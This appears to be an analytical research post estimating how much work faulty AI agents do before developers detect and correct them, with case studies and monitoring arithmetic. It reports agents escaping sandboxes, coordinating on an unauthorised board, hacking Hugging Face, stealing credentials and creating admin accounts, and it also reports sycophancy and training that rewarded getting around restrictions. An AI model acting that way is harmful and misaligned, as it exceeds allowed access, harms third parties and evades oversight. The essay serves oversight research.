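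Even with moderate assumptions, the gain from adding copies can differ greatly between activities. Ten times as many copies could scan nearly ten times as many systems in a day, but with an exponent of 0.5 they would provide only 3.2 times as much research labour. With a σ of 0.5 and a fixed supply of chips for experiments, that labour would produce about 1.5 times as much research.

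## How much activity fits into a correction window of several weeks

The correction window is the time from when a model's faulty behaviour starts until a corrected model has replaced it. In that time the developer has to detect the fault, diagnose its cause, retrain the model, test the new version and roll it out. Developers have published dates for several episodes of faulty behaviour in 2025 and 2026, though in the four below they stopped the immediate problem without retraining the model.

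### How long each part has taken

The fastest correction took five days, three to detect the problem and two to respond. It involved a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout started on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see the problem, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

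OpenAI could have caught the fault before launch. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users in a small trial liked the new version.

Diagnosis can take far longer, especially when a fault looks harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Staff first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, when ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before GPT-5.1 came out. They found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4 the following March. In training the model for an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit had spread to other conversations. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins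 to that model's prompt in Codex.

Anthropic took weeks to fix the problems behind complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate product changes and says that it had resolved all three by 20 April 2026. According to LeadDev, a publication for software managers, the changes dated from 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. The longest fault could therefore have lasted up to 47 days, while Anthropic reversed the last change after four days. Each cause was probably harder to find because the three overlapped and started on different dates.

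The most serious episode began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep agents off the internet. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the main part of the attack to 8 July and the peak to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

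OpenAI received the alert that led to its response at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents first reached the internet. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, and the next day they found evidence linking their agents to the Hugging Face break-in. They halted all training and use of the unreleased model on 25 July. On 29 July, three weeks after the agents reached the internet, they shut down one more version from the same family. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were involved.

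The time to detection depends on which warning sign counts as the first. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes on a shared server since May, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the hacking tests, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. So the company had a usable warning 22 days before it stopped the runs. All three alerts came on a weekend, which is unsurprising because a 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the hours that agents run.

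| Episode | Start | End of the immediate problem | Length | How the developer ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 days | Prompt change, then the earlier version |
| Goblins | November 2025 or earlier | March 2026, for GPT-5.4 | About 4 months | Withdrew the personality |
| Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | By 20 April 2026 | Up to 47 days | Reversed or fixed product changes |
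| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 July 2026 | 19–29 July 2026 | 12–21 days | Shut down the tests and the model |

We can't tell from these dates how long corrective retraining takes, so we have to estimate that part of the window. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks. Each used new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Ten weeks is a normal product schedule, and a company in a hurry could presumably go faster. A fault from an earlier stage of training could take much longer to remove. Dean forecasts training periods of four to eleven months for the models in AI 2027.

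Testing makes a bad update less likely, but it adds more time before a good one is released. Before the sycophancy episode, OpenAI put each candidate update through automated tests, hands-on checks by experts, safety tests and a small trial with users. Afterward, it promised to add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, an early trial for volunteers.

Three weeks is therefore a plausible correction window for a fault that the developer notices within days and can fix in post-training, but it would be much too short for a fault like the goblins.

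### Three weeks of work

The amount of activity in a window is a simple product:

$$\text{human-hours} = \text{copies} \times \text{share of time running} \times \text{speed relative to a person} \times \text{hours}$$

Three weeks have 504 hours. Dividing the result by 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time working year, converts it into person-years.

The longest possible chain of thought depends only on how fast a copy runs and for how long, because extra copies can't start a step that needs the result of the one before. In three weeks, a copy running nonstop at human speed can do 504 hours of thinking, about a quarter of a working year. At 20 times human speed, it can do about five working years' worth.

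| Workforce | Human-hours in three weeks | Person-years, at most | Longest single chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents at human speed | 5 million | 2,500 | 3 working months |
| Epoch AI's 7 million workers | 1.2 billion | 590,000 | Depends on the speed per copy |
| AI 2027's 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed | 3 billion | 1.5 million | 5 working years |

The middle row uses 168 hours per worker because Epoch AI defines a digital worker by an eight-hour day. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million workers gives a range of 34,000 to 25 million person-years. Epoch AI says in a note that it did not address how fast each system runs, so the estimate doesn't determine the length of a chain.

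All the person-year figures are upper bounds because they assume that the copies never sit idle or repeat one another's work, and that an hour of their activity is worth an hour of a person's. The first and third rows are based only on thinking speed. Epoch AI's figure accounts for the number of tokens a task takes, but only for tasks GPT-5 could already do.

If the copies are doing research, diminishing returns make the person-years in the last row much lower. With an exponent of 0.5, the 300,000 copies count as about 550, and three weeks of their work come to 2,800 person-years instead of 1.5 million. With an exponent of 0.7, the total is 34,000 person-years. If waiting for programs or experiments also limits the overall speedup to a factor of three instead of 20, the 2,800 person-years fall to about 410, and the chain of five working years falls to nine months.

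Most of that discount disappears for work that divides easily, such as scanning many separate computer systems. The same 300,000 copies would do about 226,000 person-years of such work in three weeks, even with the waiting. A single estimate of the work done in the window can therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred, depending on what the faulty copies are doing.

New chips barely change these totals. At the growth rates Epoch AI measured for the past year, the world's capacity to run agents grows by about 9% in three weeks, and computing power alone grows by less than 6%. Because the new chips arrive gradually, they would add only about half those percentages to total activity over that period.

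A developer can add agents much faster by moving chips from other uses than by installing new ones. Epoch AI reports that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month. At that pace, use grows by 60% in three weeks. An estimate of the activity in a real window therefore depends far more on whether the company was in the middle of such an expansion than on its deliveries of new hardware.

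### Three hundred million actions

Human-hours are a poor unit for someone who has to find out afterwards what the agents did. Suppose 10,000 agents each take one action a minute, a modest rate for coding agents. In three weeks they take

$$10{,}000 \times 60 \times 504 \approx 300\ \text{million actions.}$$

A reviewer who checks one action a minute for 40 hours a week gets through 7,200 in three weeks. Checking every action would take 42,000 full-time reviewers, more than four for each agent. If each agent took 100 actions an hour instead of 60, it would take 70,000 reviewers.

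Detecting a common fault takes far fewer people. If one action in 10,000 is faulty, a random sample of 30,000 actions has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty action. About 63 reviewers could check that sample in an eight-hour day. But the full record would contain about 30,000 faulty actions, and the sample would include only a few of them. The developer could quickly learn that something was wrong without knowing which files, accounts or messages to repair.

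Random sampling also fails when harmful actions are very rare. If only three of the 300 million actions were harmful, 420 reviewers would need the full three weeks to check a random 1% of all the actions, and they would have a 3% chance of finding any of the harmful ones.

AI systems can do most of this reading. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI automatically reviews its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion, and that it reviewed tens of millions of them in five months. Even 20 million would be about 130,000 a day. An OpenAI researcher adds in the discussion under *How we monitor internal coding agents* that several different monitors, including older models, check each session. This offers some protection against a model overlooking its own faults.

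The cost of such monitoring looks manageable. In Dean's forecast, the monitor costs a tenth as much to run as the models it checks and reads half of their text, which adds 5% to the computing bill. Checking everything would add 10%. For 10,000 agents, that 10% equals the cost of running 1,000 more agents, which is much cheaper than paying 42,000 people.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) provides a small real example. The log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, which would take one person about seven working weeks to review at one a minute. AI agents helped the company reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected. The safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the log because it contained attack commands, so staff ran an open model on the company's own hardware. A developer that wants a short diagnosis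 phase should probably test its review tools on such material in advance.

Automated review works only where the developer uses it. OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in research tests. The company has since extended the monitoring to training and testing. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

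### Stopping, restoring and capping

The 300 million actions assume that the developer leaves the faulty model running at full strength until a replacement is ready, which would be a strange thing to do with a dangerous fault. If the developer detects the fault after a time *d* and then lets only a share *f* of the activity continue until the end of the window, *T*, the total is

$$\text{actions} = \text{actions per hour} \times \left[\,d + f\,(T - d)\,\right]$$

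The table applies this to the same 10,000 agents, which take 14.4 million actions a day. Detection comes after two days in every row except the last. The restored version takes over at a steady rate over one day, roughly as the older GPT-4o did. The five-and-a-half-hour delay is OpenAI's from 19 July.

| Response | Actions by the faulty model |
|---|---|
| Keep running until the replacement on day 21 | 302 million |
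| Correct half of the copies at detection | 166 million |
| Cap use at a tenth from detection | 56 million |
| Restore an earlier version over 24 hours | 36 million |
| Stop everything 5.5 hours after detection | 32 million |
| Stop everything within an hour of the first fault | 0.6 million |

Restoring and stopping differ little in this example because neither affects the actions taken in the two days before detection. Retraining a week faster would prevent 100 million actions in the first row and none in the last three. Once a developer is able and willing to stop the model, the total depends almost entirely on the time to detection.

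A cap reduces the count as much as correcting the same share of copies, but a developer can often do better by choosing which uses to cap than by capping at random. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of replies and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so withdrawing it could remove most of the fault with little loss of use. However, OpenAI needed months to learn where the fault was concentrated.

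Changing the instructions that a model reads can also work within hours. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its production prompt and agent software could make models over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. At a hundredth of the original rate, three weeks of activity produces about as many faulty actions as five hours did before. The fault remains in the weights, though, so the model loses this protection when someone runs it with other instructions. OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove the prompt's ban on goblins, which is harmless, but letting users remove instructions against hacking would be unsafe.

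Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault. Returning to the previous GPT-4o was enough because the problem came with one update. The goblins had been spreading since GPT-5.1, so going back one version would have achieved little. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from the unreleased model, since they might have inherited its behaviour.

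A stop also has to reach every copy. OpenAI's staff believed by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the model family, but they then found a remaining version, which they closed on 29 July. A company that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies other people run.

Changes that agents make to other systems can remain after the agents have stopped and the correction window for their weights has closed. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access to an OpenAI server using material that earlier agents had left there. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

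### How much harm the activity does

Most of the work a faulty model does in three weeks may be good. If 0.1% of the 300 million actions, or 300,000, are misdirected, and the developer can reverse all but one in a thousand of those, about 300 lasting errors remain. How much they matter depends on what they are, since deleting the only copy of a company's records is worse than misnaming millions of files.

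The attack on Hugging Face involved very little activity compared with these estimates. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the number of reconstructed actions per day.

| Date in July 2026 | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

The total is about 17,600 actions, which ten thousand agents taking one action a minute would reach in under two minutes. The Decoder says the actions took two and a half days, but the daily counts cover about four and a half. Over the longer period, the average was 163 actions an hour, and the busiest day averaged 320 an hour.

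METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). If all 1,200 had run at human speed for all seven days, their time would come to about 100 person-years. The true figure must be much lower, since Hugging Face describes the attackers' environments as short-lived. The log contains 17,600 actions, only about 25 for each of the 700 attackers, although it can't include everything the agents did on other systems.

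The speed at which the activity spread was more alarming than its volume. One agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of others were using it within hours. OpenAI's timeline puts the first confirmed leak at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and 26 minutes later an agent had shared Hugging Face credentials with the rest. The agents downloaded private source code about 44 hours after the first leak.

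These events differ in how far anyone can undo them. Hugging Face could cancel the credentials and rebuild the affected machines, but it can't make copied source code secret again by changing its own systems. A stop one day after the first leak would have prevented the code download but not the theft of the credentials, and a corrected model three weeks later would have prevented neither.

The sycophancy episode was the opposite case, with a huge number of people exposed and little harm in a typical reply. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Judging by ChatGPT's traffic that summer, the model probably sent billions of replies in those five days. Most may have been no worse than too flattering, but someone who left a job or stopped a treatment with the model's encouragement may not have been able to reverse the decision,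 and restoring the old version didn't help that person. Nobody has published a count of such cases, so the number of replies is a very poor guide to the total harm.

It makes sense to limit what agents can do as well as how many run. An agent that needs approval before it deletes data or sends money can still make millions of small mistakes in a correction window, but the developer has a chance to catch the few that would be permanent. OpenAI reports that its system for reviewing risky commands before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face session it tested, though the system was not in use for those tests.

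### Is retraining too slow?

The pessimistic argument is that agents work so fast that everything important happens before a company can retrain the model. One fast copy could do five working years of work in three weeks, which is enough for a long and complicated project. At the 50 times human speed that AI 2027 describes for September 2027, one copy could do more than twelve working years of work in the same time.

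Slow diagnosis also gives a fault time to spread into later models. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data, and it describes a loop in which training on a model's own output strengthens the habit. In Dean's forecast, generating training data takes about a fifth of the leading company's computing power. If a fault like this were dangerous and hard to see, a developer could correct one model and then find that its successor had learned the same behaviour.

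However, retraining doesn't have to be fast if the faulty model isn't running. OpenAI published its technical account of the Hugging Face incident in late August, about five weeks after it connected its agents to the break-in. Its staff had searched millions of past training and test sessions for the causes and concluded, among other things, that some training tasks had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions when the intended tools didn't work. By the time the account appeared, the main model involved had been switched off for a month, so the delay gave that model no extra time to act.

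This second argument seems right for faults that the developer has noticed and is willing to act on, but developers may not always be willing. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked the suspicious activity to a particular test and let the test continue. Stopping it would have disrupted little, since no customers depended on the run. A company whose own engineers and paying customers rely on a model all day would face much more pressure to keep it running during an investigation. Stopping is less disruptive when other models are available. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, other models soon took up most of the freed computing power, but a fault shared by all of a company's recent models would leave it no such alternative.

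OpenAI has since adopted a rule that removes some of this discretion. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

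On 19 July, the rule would have called for a pause at 12:33, half an hour after the 12:03 alert. At 14:43, agents stole further credentials, which they used to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the runs almost three hours after that. The pause would have prevented this theft, but it would have come eight days too late to help Hugging Face.

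Even if a false alarm triggered the rule every day and paused all 10,000 agents for half an hour, the company would lose only 5,000 agent-hours a day, or 2% of its agents' working time. A greater danger is that staff get used to false alarms and start dismissing real ones too quickly.

Retraining speed still matters when every earlier version has the fault, because the company and its customers then lose a day of useful work for each day the model is paused. The longer retraining takes, the more tempting it is to switch the model back on with only a changed prompt. Neither faster retraining nor a strict pause rule helps with a fault that nobody has noticed, and the agents keep working at full speed until someone finds it.
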